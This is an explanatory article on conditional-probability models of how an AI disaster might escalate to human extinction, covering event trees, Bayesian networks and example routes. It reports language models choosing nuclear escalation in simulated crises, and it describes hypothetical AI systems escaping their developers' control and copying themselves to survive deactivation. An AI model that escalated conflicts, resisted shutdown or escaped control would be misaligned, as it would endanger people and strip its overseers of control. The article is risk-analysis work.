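# Estimating how an AI catastrophe could escalate to human extinction: models built from conditional probabilities

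## What a staged model of escalation is

A staged model of escalation estimates the probability that a first disaster leads, through a series of events, to human extinction. An analyst divides the path into steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Engineers have used the method since the 1970s to study accidents in nuclear power plants. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival later applied it to nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence.

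One possible chain of escalation has four events. A group uses an AI system to mount a crippling attack on a nuclear-armed state. The state blames a rival power, rightly or wrongly, and the two go to war. One side starts to lose and uses nuclear weapons, and the other replies in kind. The exchange kills a large part of humanity, harvests fail for years, and eventually nobody survives. Each event makes the next more likely but not certain, and the chain can stop at any step if, for example, the attack fails, the governments agree to a ceasefire, or enough people find food. The last step is the hardest to defend. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* leaves it unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation could cause actual extinction, although the scale of the harm strongly justifies preventing them.

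An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI is a main cause and a large share of humanity dies; forecasters usually set the threshold at 10% of people within five years. Extinction means that no humans remain. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. A war that killed three billion people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors could never recover. An existential catastrophe might also involve no deaths, for example if people remained prosperous but permanently lost all influence over their future.

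Indirect risk is the part of extinction risk that runs through an earlier, lesser catastrophe, as in the chain above. Direct risk is the rest. Other writers use these terms differently, which makes numbers from different sources harder to compare. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call a risk direct if it would kill everyone outright and indirect if it would take away humanity's long-term ability to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the terms to distinguish harm an AI system causes by its own actions from harm it causes through the people and institutions that use it.

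### The multiplication rule

For any three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. Put some invented numbers on the opening chain, for a period of ten years. The attack has a 10% chance. War has a 5% chance given the attack, and a nuclear exchange has a 20% chance given both the attack and the war. The product is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A fourth factor, say a 2% chance that nobody survives given everything before it, brings the result down to one in 50,000.

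The rule is easier to understand with counts. Suppose the attack happens in 10,000 of 100,000 possible versions of the decade. A great-power war also happens in 500 of those 10,000, a nuclear exchange happens in 100 of those 500, and nobody survives in 2 of those 100.

The model does not assume that the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The 5% already includes any effect the attack has on the probability of war. But every factor after the first must be a conditional probability, and it is easy to use an unconditional one by mistake, because a published estimate of the chance of great-power war this decade covers wars from every cause.

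Suppose that war also breaks out in 900 of the 90,000 versions without an attack, and that 90 of those wars turn nuclear. The overall chance of war is then 1,400 in 100,000, or 1.4%, and the overall chance of a nuclear exchange is 190 in 100,000, or 0.19%. An analyst who multiplied these figures by the 10% chance of an attack would get 0.10 × 0.014 × 0.0019, or about 2.7 in a million. The right answer is 1,000 in a million, almost 400 times as high. The error comes entirely from using overall probabilities instead of conditional ones.

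A milder version of the mistake is to condition on the previous step alone. In the same imaginary decade 190 of all 1,400 wars turn nuclear, about 14%, against 20% of the wars that began with the attack. With 14% the answer falls to roughly 0.7 in a thousand, which hardly matters beside the uncertainty in the inputs. It could matter a great deal if the attack had also knocked out the communication lines that two governments need to arrange a ceasefire. That is why the last factor in the rule carries both earlier events. (Conditions that make several steps likelier at once, such as high international tension, raise further problems when it comes to estimating the factors.)

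### Extinction with and without an earlier catastrophe

One chain is one route. To see how much of the total risk such routes could account for, let C now stand for the catastrophe and E for the end point. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the full accounting:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E without C).

Let E be human extinction and C an earlier, lesser catastrophe. The indirect risk of extinction is P(C) × P(E|C), and the direct risk is P(E without C). Every possible future either contains C or doesn't, so the two terms cover every future in which extinction happens and count none of them twice.

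Staged models estimate the product P(C) × P(E|C). As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, reporting that product as the risk of extinction assumes that P(E without C) is zero. Their example of an omitted route is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions to automated systems until they can no longer take them back, without any disaster marking the change. For extinction in the strict sense, the obvious example is an AI system that kills everyone in a single campaign, with no smaller catastrophe beforehand and so no war or failed recovery to assign a probability to. Suppose P(C) is 5% and P(E|C) is 2%, which makes the indirect risk 0.1%, and suppose the direct risk is 0.3%. An analyst who reports 0.1% has left out three quarters of the total. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission, because 0.1% is correct for the routes it covers.

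The forecasting definition of catastrophe, at least 10% of humanity dead within five years, also covers a campaign that kills everyone within a month. If C is defined this way, P(E|C) combines lesser disasters that escalated with sudden extinctions that were never lesser disasters. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of questions on a public forecasting site, includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The answer is useful, but it isn't the probability that a disaster with billions of survivors gets worse. To estimate that probability, a modeller has to exclude sudden extinction from C, for example by requiring that at least half of humanity is still alive a year after the first mass deaths. Faster extinctions then count towards P(E without C), which the modeller has to estimate separately.

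The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not one event causes the other. P(C) × P(E|C) equals P(E) × P(C|E), so an analyst gets the same number by working back from the end point to the catastrophe. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control, causes a catastrophe in its first month and kills everyone else in its second year. This future counts towards P(C) × P(E|C), even though the extinction would still have happened if the authorities had averted the catastrophe without regaining control of the system. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate account of how the catastrophe contributes to the end point before anyone describes the extinction as a consequence of it.

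They also warn against using P(E|C) alone to measure how well the world is doing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, split evenly between mild catastrophes, which lead to extinction 1% of the time, and severe ones, which do so 9% of the time. P(E|C) is then 5%, and the joint risk of catastrophe and extinction is 0.5%. Preventing all the mild catastrophes would raise P(E|C) to 9% but lower the joint risk to 0.45%.

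### What to fix before giving a number

A probability of escalation means little until the analyst has fixed the first event, the end point and the period.

"An AI-enabled attack" is too loose a definition of the first event. If any use of AI counts, almost every attack will soon qualify, and the model becomes a model of attacks in general. Sienicki and Sienicki note that cyber incidents, military errors and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI, so the analyst has to say what difference AI makes to their likelihood or scale. Assigning a cause is also difficult later in the model. The Metaculus series sorts catastrophes by cause, and a forecaster could reasonably file the opening chain under nuclear war, AI, or both. Its questions also ask about any catastrophe before 2100, not only the first. A commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism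 Forum post by the series' developer, observed that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count, so the answers should not be treated as shares of a single total.

For the end point, the choices in use differ by several orders of magnitude in how many people they leave alive.

| End point | What counts | Survivors, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, in the Metaculus series | Population falls by at least 10% in five years or less | Up to 7.2 billion |
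| Near-extinction, in the same series | Population falls by at least 10% within 5 years and at least 95% within 25 years | Up to 400 million |
| Stand-in for extinction in some forecasts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Up to 4,999 |
| Human extinction, in Sienicki and Sienicki | No living members of the species | None |
| Irreversible civilisational collapse, in Sienicki and Sienicki | Permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilisational future | Any number |
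| Permanent disempowerment, in Sienicki and Sienicki | Permanent loss of influence over civilisation's course and of the means to regain it | Any number, possibly prosperous |

A census could show whether either forecasting threshold had been met. Any event that meets the 95% threshold also meets the 10% threshold, so dividing the 95% forecast by the 10% forecast gives a proper conditional probability. But the 95% threshold is a long way from extinction, because an event can meet it and leave 400 million people alive. The stricter stand-in allows only 5,000. Reducing 400 million survivors to 5,000 would take some further cause of death that reached people who had already lived through the worst. The 95% threshold also misses any extinction that takes centuries.

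Sienicki and Sienicki's three end points are closer to what most people worry about, but a census couldn't establish two of them, collapse and disempowerment, because both must be permanent. Failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible, so a modeller who measures only that should report it as a failure to recover by that date. Sienicki and Sienicki also don't count humanity as extinct while anyone survives, even if the survivors are too few or too infertile to sustain a population. Showing that such survivors would die out takes a separate argument about biology and remaining technology.

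The three can also overlap, so the chances of avoiding each one can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each one after a given catastrophe. Multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three, but only if they are independent once the catastrophe has happened. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

A staged model has to specify both the window in which the first event may happen, such as the next ten years or the years to 2100, and how long it then follows the consequences. An attack in the last year of the window could start a war two years later, and famine deaths could continue for a decade. If the chance of war given the attack covers one year and the chance of nuclear use covers the whole war, the analyst should say so and check that there is no gap in time between them.

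### Where the method comes from

Engineers turned to staged models because they had too few accidents to count. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor could kill 3,400 people if it lost its coolant and its emergency cooling and containment then failed. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, relied on a poll of experts for the probability, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Later attempts to calculate such probabilities went badly wrong. General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail at about one in 400 trillion, while the Commission's staff put it at one in a thousand.

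Fault trees and event trees made a more careful calculation possible. Bell Labs devised the fault tree in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. It starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap. An event tree works forward from a first event to its possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, as the first large-scale application of both.

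The study's appendix on method, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), works through the example of a broken coolant pipe. After the break, four things should happen: the reactor shuts down, emergency cooling reaches the core, filters or sprays remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and another system removes the remaining heat so that pressure doesn't burst the building. Each can succeed or fail, which gives at most sixteen sequences, and fewer because some failures make others certain or irrelevant. Fault trees can supply the probabilities on the branches. An escalation model has the same structure, with the attack in place of the broken pipe and a ceasefire in place of emergency cooling.

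Event trees descend from the decision trees that business analysts used. The study's engineers changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so few human decisions come between the broken pipe and the outcome. In an escalation chain, people make decisions at almost every branch, partly by guessing what their opponents will do. Engineers can test a valve a thousand times to estimate how often it fails, but nobody can test a head of state that way. A branch probability in a war model is therefore a judgement about what people will choose.

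Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, its calculations and its comparisons with other risks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later account, the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the uncertainty justified. The Commission partially rejected the study in 1979. The study's reputation then recovered, largely because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident. Judging by that record, a list of the places where a system can fail is more useful than the headline probability, and there is a good case for reading escalation models the same way.

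Researchers then applied the method to events without precedent. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how they treat such an event as the end of a chain whose earlier steps have happened before, and multiply the conditional probabilities along the chain. Hellman estimated the probability of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 by multiplying estimates for four steps. Others used fault trees for nuclear war and for AI. Beard and colleagues rate simple chains low for rigour, and one of their examples shows why. Two groups estimated the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more dangerous. Both used the same two steps, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

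For extinction in general, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg proposed a division into three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out long-term recovery. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it gets past response given that it got past prevention, and e the probability that it gets past resilience given both. This is the multiplication rule with each factor tied to something people could strengthen, and halving any one of the three halves p. In the opening chain c is the 10% chance of the attack and e is the 2% chance that nobody survives. War and nuclear exchange both belong to g, which comes to 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%.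 The authors classify a similar case themselves, a conventional proxy war that escalates to nuclear war and an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

Three factors suit a single hazard, such as an asteroid or a virus, better than a chain in which one disaster sets off another of a different kind. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues account for such chains with "risk factors", conditions that weaken defences against many threats but would not cause extinction themselves. They count global catastrophes among these. They illustrate the idea on a small scale with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which a terrorist attack indirectly removed a safeguard against collisions. The attack, at one airport, diverted planes to another, where the extra traffic blocked the routes that normally kept taxiing aircraft apart from those taking off, and two planes collided on the runway. Cotton-Barratt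 and colleagues did not model such interactions between layers or between risks, so most of the work of building an escalation model remains to be done.

The method is harder to apply to AI because its engineering version assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail before it fails. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems, whose uses are open-ended and whose inner workings are opaque. A tree drawn for an AI catastrophe is therefore probably missing some branches.

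## Drawing the routes from an AI disaster to extinction

An analyst draws the diagram before estimating any probabilities. The analyst writes down the first event, draws a branch for each thing that could happen next, and repeats this at the end of every branch until each path reaches either extinction or an exit, a point where escalation stops. The branches leaving any one point must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to one. "The government uses military force within a month" and "it does not" meet this requirement, but "the government retaliates" and "the government negotiates" do not, since a government can do both.

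Every step needs at least one exit. Most exits are things people do, so each label should include who acts and what they need to do it. "Tensions ease" is too vague to estimate. "The two leaders speak directly and agree to a ceasefire" is better, and it prompts the analyst to check whether the leaders would still have a working line of communication after the attack.

Some real exits from escalation have depended on one person. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis that was out of radio contact and under depth charges. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain down. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker, decided that a report of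 incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues think a nuclear counterstrike would have been likely if he had. That is a guess, since his superiors might also have doubted the report, and a careful tree would include a separate branch for their decision.

Each arrow also needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki make this a rule because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For instance, good evidence that AI helps hackers does little to show whether a hacked government would go to war. In practice, the argument is a sentence or two beside each arrow, explaining why the first event makes the second more likely and what would prevent the second.

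Analysts will find little to write about the exits from some steps. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing incidents in which an AI system operates outside human control, but very little about how to handle them once they begin. His proposed framework divides the task of managing these incidents into response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means infrastructure and institutions that keep the damage from becoming catastrophic. Both belong on the diagram as exits, even where nobody knows how well they would work.

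### An attack blamed on the wrong state

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could help attackers evade detection and cover their tracks. Attacks would then become more likely, because attackers who expect to stay hidden have less reason to fear retaliation. The conflict could also widen, because a government that cannot tell who attacked it may strike back at an uninvolved country. These effects belong at different places in the diagram because the first changes how often the chain starts and the second changes what follows.

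There is better evidence that a cyberattack could disable critical infrastructure than that it would start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2015 case in which a Russian military unit broke into the Ukrainian power grid and cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. They also claim that a cyberattack that does physical damage counts as an act of war and so brings a full military response. Their example doesn't support this, because Ukraine, much the weaker side, did not respond that way. A far larger attack on a nuclear-armed state might bring such a response, but that is a judgement about an event without precedent.

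In an exercise from the *Infinite Potential* series by the policy research organisation RAND, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council advising the president during a global cyberattack. About one week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, with no known motive, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND lists attribution, or identifying who is responsible, among the main things participants needed to shape an international response. The exercise supports making attribution a separate step in the diagram. It doesn't show how often a government would misidentify the attacker, because the organisers told participants who was responsible.

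Automated defences could reduce the chances to stop escalation along this route. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and that might later have launched counterattacks without a human decision. If several states adopted automatic retaliation, an error could set off attacks and counterattacks too fast for anyone to intervene, which they call a "flash war". They compare it to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes. The market recovered quickly, but a flash war might not be reversible. A diagram of this route can therefore include a branch where leaders talk before responding only if the automated systems would leave them time to do so.

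A war could also start without any attack, and a model whose first event is an attack does not cover such wars. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an adversary's rapidly evolving AI-enabled military capabilities could lead to aggression and escalation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) They recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. Hendrycks and colleagues add that when weapons change quickly, states find it harder to judge their chances of winning and may wrongly believe that a war would benefit them.

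### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to find out whether the models escalate conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models of that period. Each model ran eight fictional nations, choosing their diplomatic and military actions turn by turn. The simulations began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some runs, in patterns that were hard to predict, and their nations tended to build up arms against one another. In rare cases, the models used nuclear weapons.

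Jensen and colleagues (2025) used their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* to ask seven models for recommendations in 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were markedly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the choice of model could matter as much as the decision to use one. The models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or the United Kingdom.

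*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. It set three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although full strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

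It would be a mistake to use that 95% as the probability on a branch. The games pitted AI models against each other, with no human leader who could overrule them and no population that would die. Payne designed the situation to be a nuclear crisis, and 21 games among three models is a small sample. Rivera and colleagues found a much lower frequency using different models in a different game, and it is hard to know how much each difference contributed to the gap. The studies are relevant to an escalation model only where officials would delegate a decision to an AI model or rely heavily on its advice, and they don't show how often officials would do that. They do justify a separate branch for such reliance, with fewer or weaker exits on the side where an AI model is advising.

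### Releasing AI that nobody can control

A government that is losing a war might deploy an AI system it does not trust. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they use them, and a 99% chance of losing the war if they don't. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders might accept a 10% risk even of human extinction, because people fighting a war often see defeat as the end of everything that matters to them.

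The argument depends on how much worse than defeat the leaders think extinction is. Let D be the cost they attach to defeat and X the cost they attach to extinction. If the AI weapons would guarantee victory unless they escaped control, and an escape would mean extinction, the leaders prefer to use them when

0.10 × X < 0.99 × D,

which holds whenever X is less than 9.9 times D. Leaders who care about the rest of humanity, or about their own descendants, would probably put X much higher than that. The example therefore works best for a leadership that expects to be killed if it loses. It works better still if the leaders doubt that the risk is really 10%, which they might, since engineers under wartime pressure would have reasons to be optimistic.

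Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War as a precedent, because both sides kept building weapons although each feared that a nuclear war could destroy it. Sienicki and Sienicki point to game-theoretic models and an experiment in which participants chose between safer and less safe development under competition. They add that incentives, liability and coordination can change the outcome, and that applying these results to real development requires checking the assumptions. The Cold War is also evidence that a race can end without catastrophe, since neither side launched a nuclear attack.

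The same pressure might follow a disaster without a war. A government whose power grid and hospitals had failed could hand them to an untested AI system because no human team could restore them in time. This route has had less attention, and there are different ways to stop it from escalating. Allies can help because there is no fighting, and the government may be able to run the system in one region first.

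The diagram should include two more exits. Engineers may keep or regain control of the system, in which case the war goes on without it. Rivals could also have prepared a way to shut down dangerous systems without either side gaining an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a "symmetric international off-switch", which countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China would negotiate in advance. Countries already at war would struggle to set one up.

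### Destroying infrastructure to stop a runaway AI

An attempt to stop an AI system could do more damage than the system had done so far. Switching it off works for a model that runs on known machines. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this might not be enough in other cases, because copies of the system may run in many data centres and countries, people and other software may already have acted on its outputs, and essential services may depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system with goals of its own might make backups in case people deactivated some copies.

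Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what a government could do about an AI system that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent threat. He considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and a specialised AI tool built to fight the rogue one, which he chose because one state could in principle carry out each of them alone and quickly. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none of them was reliable and all of them risked catastrophic collateral damage.

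A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a very wide area. The pulse would probably have to cover several countries, some of them nuclear-armed. Officers in the nuclear-armed countries would see a missile launch and then lose much of their communications, which is also how a surprise nuclear attack might begin. A warning beforehand could provide an exit from this route, if the other governments believed it. An internet shutdown is less likely to look like an attack, but it would cut off payments, logistics, emergency services and the channels governments would use to explain what they were doing.

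There are no past cases of this route, so it rests on analysis alone. It is still worth drawing because it starts from a danger that might otherwise have ended short of extinction. If the runaway system would have caused serious but limited harm, the tree needs a branch for whether the government knows that, since a government that overestimates the threat is the most likely to use a destructive remedy.

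### A second shock before recovery

Some disasters matter mainly because they leave people less able to cope with the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways several services can fail at once. A shared weakness, such as the same faulty software, may bring them down together. Or one failure may cause another. Without electricity, communications fail, and then the companies that deliver food and fuel can't coordinate. A separate backup supplier provides an exit in the second case, but not in the first if it runs the same software.

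Sienicki and Sienicki describe how the damage can then reinforce itself. Repair crews, for example, need communications to restore communications. A society may still have its engineers, spare parts and food stocks but be unable to get them where people need them. They cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, who modelled interdependent networks and found a coupled system more vulnerable than its parts considered separately. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the finding comes from specific models, and that applying it to a real country requires data on that country's dependencies and protections.

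The second shock could be unrelated to the first, such as a pandemic that would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection, and health services could not prevent that even with working laboratories and telephones. If the second shock is independent, its probability depends mostly on how long recovery takes, so the analyst should draw the duration of the disruption as a step with its own branches ("power returns within a month", "power returns later"). If the first disaster makes the second more likely, for example because laboratories lose power to their containment systems, the diagram also needs an arrow from the first to the second.

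### How the sources of risk feed one another

The routes so far have been sequences of events, but Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how one condition can affect another, which is harder to fit into a sequence. A race between companies could lead one of them to spend less on information security, so that someone steals or leaks a powerful model and a malicious group gets hold of it. A race and a poor safety culture together could lead researchers to mistake general progress in capabilities for progress in safety, which speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the results. A military arms race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, and any later loss of control kills more people.

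These examples are meant to show that links exist, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure how strong the links are. The examples matter to a modeller because the intensity of competition affects how likely a misuse attack is, how likely leaders are to release an untested system, and how bad the release would be. A diagram that gives each of these a separate cause leaves out that connection.

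### How finely to split

The most detailed advice on splitting a risk into steps comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. Modellers choose scenarios, break each one into quantities that an expert can estimate, and estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each indicator should change the estimate of each quantity, and combine the estimates by simulation.

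They tested the method on cyberattacks, measured harm in dollars, and do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop of 22 experts, focus on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and on some forms of loss of control. Both works deal mainly with harms far short of extinction. Their advice on drawing a model carries over reasonably well to extinction, but nobody has tested it on a chain of events that includes a war.

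Murray and colleagues' way of choosing scenarios is easy to adapt to escalation. For cyberattacks, they listed types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence systems, and kept those with historical precedents or in which AI would make a large difference, along with a few novel ones. An escalation modeller could list first events, the states involved and the relations between them, and prune the combinations in the same way, though the historical record would be much less help.

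Splitting a step into narrower ones makes the questions easier to answer, and a detailed model can reveal a bottleneck that a single intervention could block. But Murray and colleagues also list reasons to stop splitting. An expert who estimates a broad step draws on everything they know about how it could happen. If the analyst replaces that step with one particular sequence, the estimate omits the other ways. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers describe no coherent scenario.

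An analyst might split the step from attack to war into "the government blames a rival", "the government uses force" and "the rival fights back". The split is useful because better forensic investigation would change only the first of these probabilities. But another power might also attack the country while it was weak, without any misplaced blame. An expert who estimated the probability of war given the attack as a single step would probably have allowed for that. The split version omits this route unless the analyst draws a separate branch.

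Murray and colleagues stop splitting steps when an expert can estimate each one and further detail would introduce more error than it removed. They leave out steps that are not necessary for the outcome or that would count the same failure twice. They also avoid steps at which different outcomes lead to different paths. That rule makes sense for a sequence in which an attacker either gets through each barrier or doesn't, but it fits escalation badly because an escalation tree consists largely of branching steps. For example, a war that turns nuclear and a war in which one side releases an uncontrolled AI system have different consequences, and the analyst has to follow both.

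The workshop participants doubted that added complexity is worthwhile when data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues warn that detail can make a model seem accurate even though its results depend on poorly grounded assumptions. The number of possible links between quantities also grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to forty-five among ten. A reasonable rule for escalation models is to split a step where a different person decides, where a different way out becomes available, or where there is better evidence for the parts than for the whole.

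Expert review can catch some mistakes. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and cybersecurity has many recorded incidents. Reviewers of an escalation tree have no comparable record to check it against, so they are probably more useful for finding missing branches and exits than for correcting numbers.

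### When a tree is enough

A tree works well if the model has one first event, a clear order of steps and few conditions that affect several steps. It becomes awkward when routes merge or share a condition. Suppose an analyst thinks that high tension between two states makes misplaced blame, war and nuclear use all more likely. The analyst can make "tension is high" the first branch and draw the rest of the tree twice, once for each answer. That is often the best solution for one shared condition, but four such conditions, each either present or absent, would require sixteen copies.

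A Bayesian network avoids the copying. Each box in the diagram stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from one box to another if the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Every box has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of the boxes that point to it, its "parents". Take five yes-or-no variables: high tension (T), broken communications (K), blame of a rival (B), war (W) and nuclear use (N). Suppose that blame depends on tension and communications, war on tension and blame, and nuclear use on tension, communications and war. Then

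P(T, K, B, W, N) = P(T) × P(K) × P(B|T, K) × P(W|T, B) × P(N|T, K, W).

This is the multiplication rule with some of the conditions removed. The tables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 18 probabilities. A full tree over the same five variables needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. (Both counts fall if the analyst drops impossible branches, such as nuclear use in this conflict without a war.)

Each arrow the analyst leaves out reduces the number of probabilities to estimate, but leaving it out is also a claim about the world. By drawing no arrow from blame to nuclear use, the analyst claims that once a war has started, and given the tension and the state of communications, the original accusation no longer affects whether anyone uses nuclear weapons. A critic could reasonably disagree, since a government that believes it suffered an unprovoked attack may fight harder. Such disagreements are much easier to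 discuss with a diagram than with a list of multiplied numbers.

In a network, the table for a box doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no parent, so a box with six such parents needs 64 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, in which an event affects something that later affects it in turn, as when each side in a war reacts to the other. An analyst can draw separate boxes for successive periods, but this requires many more tables. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use networks to judge whether AI-enabled cyber threats have crossed a threshold that calls for government action, with defensive measures as boxes in the diagram. They found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

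Many workshop participants thought the field should expect to use several models with different structures. If a tree and a network both show that restoring communications reduces risk more than improving forensic investigation, that result is useful even if their total risk estimates differ widely. For someone with time for only one model, a tree with one or two shared conditions at its root is probably the better choice, because others can check it by hand.

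### Starting from the attack or from extinction

Murray and colleagues combine the forward direction of an event tree with the backward direction of a fault tree. They estimate how often attackers start an attack, then work backward from the harm to the events required for the attack to succeed. Jackson and colleagues describe another method for AI, from Wisakanto and colleagues, that traces paths in both directions.

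Working forward is good for finding unintended consequences and points where the chain could end before extinction, because the analyst keeps asking what people would do next. But analysts who work this way tend to stop too early. A chain that begins with a cyberattack feels complete once billions of people have died, so the analyst may write "extinction" on the next branch without explaining how the survivors would die.

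Working backward starts from extinction, which means that every group of people has died or failed to have surviving children, including those on remote islands, in countries that took no part in any war, and in places with food stores. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an explanation of why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. For a nuclear war, the explanation might begin with failed harvests, and for a pandemic, with a pathogen that reached isolated communities. A runaway AI system might keep searching for survivors. Working backward also identifies paths to extinction that involve no earlier disaster, which a forward tree that starts from an attack cannot include.

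An analyst who draws the routes both forward from the disaster and backward from extinction will usually find that the two diagrams don't meet. The forward diagram ends with a devastated world, and the backward one begins with a last surviving group that something still has to kill. The analyst should show this gap as a separate step.

### An example tree

In this example, the first event is an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts power and communications across much of a nuclear-armed state. The analyst has set a time window for the attack and a longer one for its consequences.

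- Does the government blame another nuclear-armed state?
  - No. Investigators find the real attacker, or the government waits for better evidence. Exit.
  - Yes. Does it respond with military force?
    - No. It imposes sanctions or replies with a limited cyberattack, and the other side lets the matter rest. Exit.
    - Yes. Do the two sides stop fighting before either expects to be defeated?
      - Yes. A neutral government carries messages and they agree to a ceasefire. Exit.
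      - No. What does the losing side do first?
        - It fights on with conventional weapons or accepts terms. Exit.
        - It uses nuclear weapons.
        - It releases a military AI system that its engineers cannot reliably control.

The last two branches continue separately. After nuclear use:

- Does the exchange stop while most of the world can still feed itself?
  - Yes. The war is a catastrophe for the countries involved, and other countries send help. Exit.
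  - No. Go on to the question of survival.

After the release of the AI system:

- Do the engineers keep control of it, or regain it?
  - Yes. The losing side again has to choose between accepting terms and using nuclear weapons, so the analyst copies those branches here.
  - No. Do other governments stop the system without destroying the power and communications that their own people need?
    - Yes. Exit.
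    - No. Go on to the question of survival.

The question of survival is the same in both cases:

- Do some communities keep enough food, clean water and working knowledge to last through the first years?
  - Yes. Does a second shock, such as a pandemic, reach them before they recover?
    - No. Humanity survives. Exit.
    - Yes. Does any community that can sustain itself come through?
      - Yes. Exit.
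      - No. Extinction.
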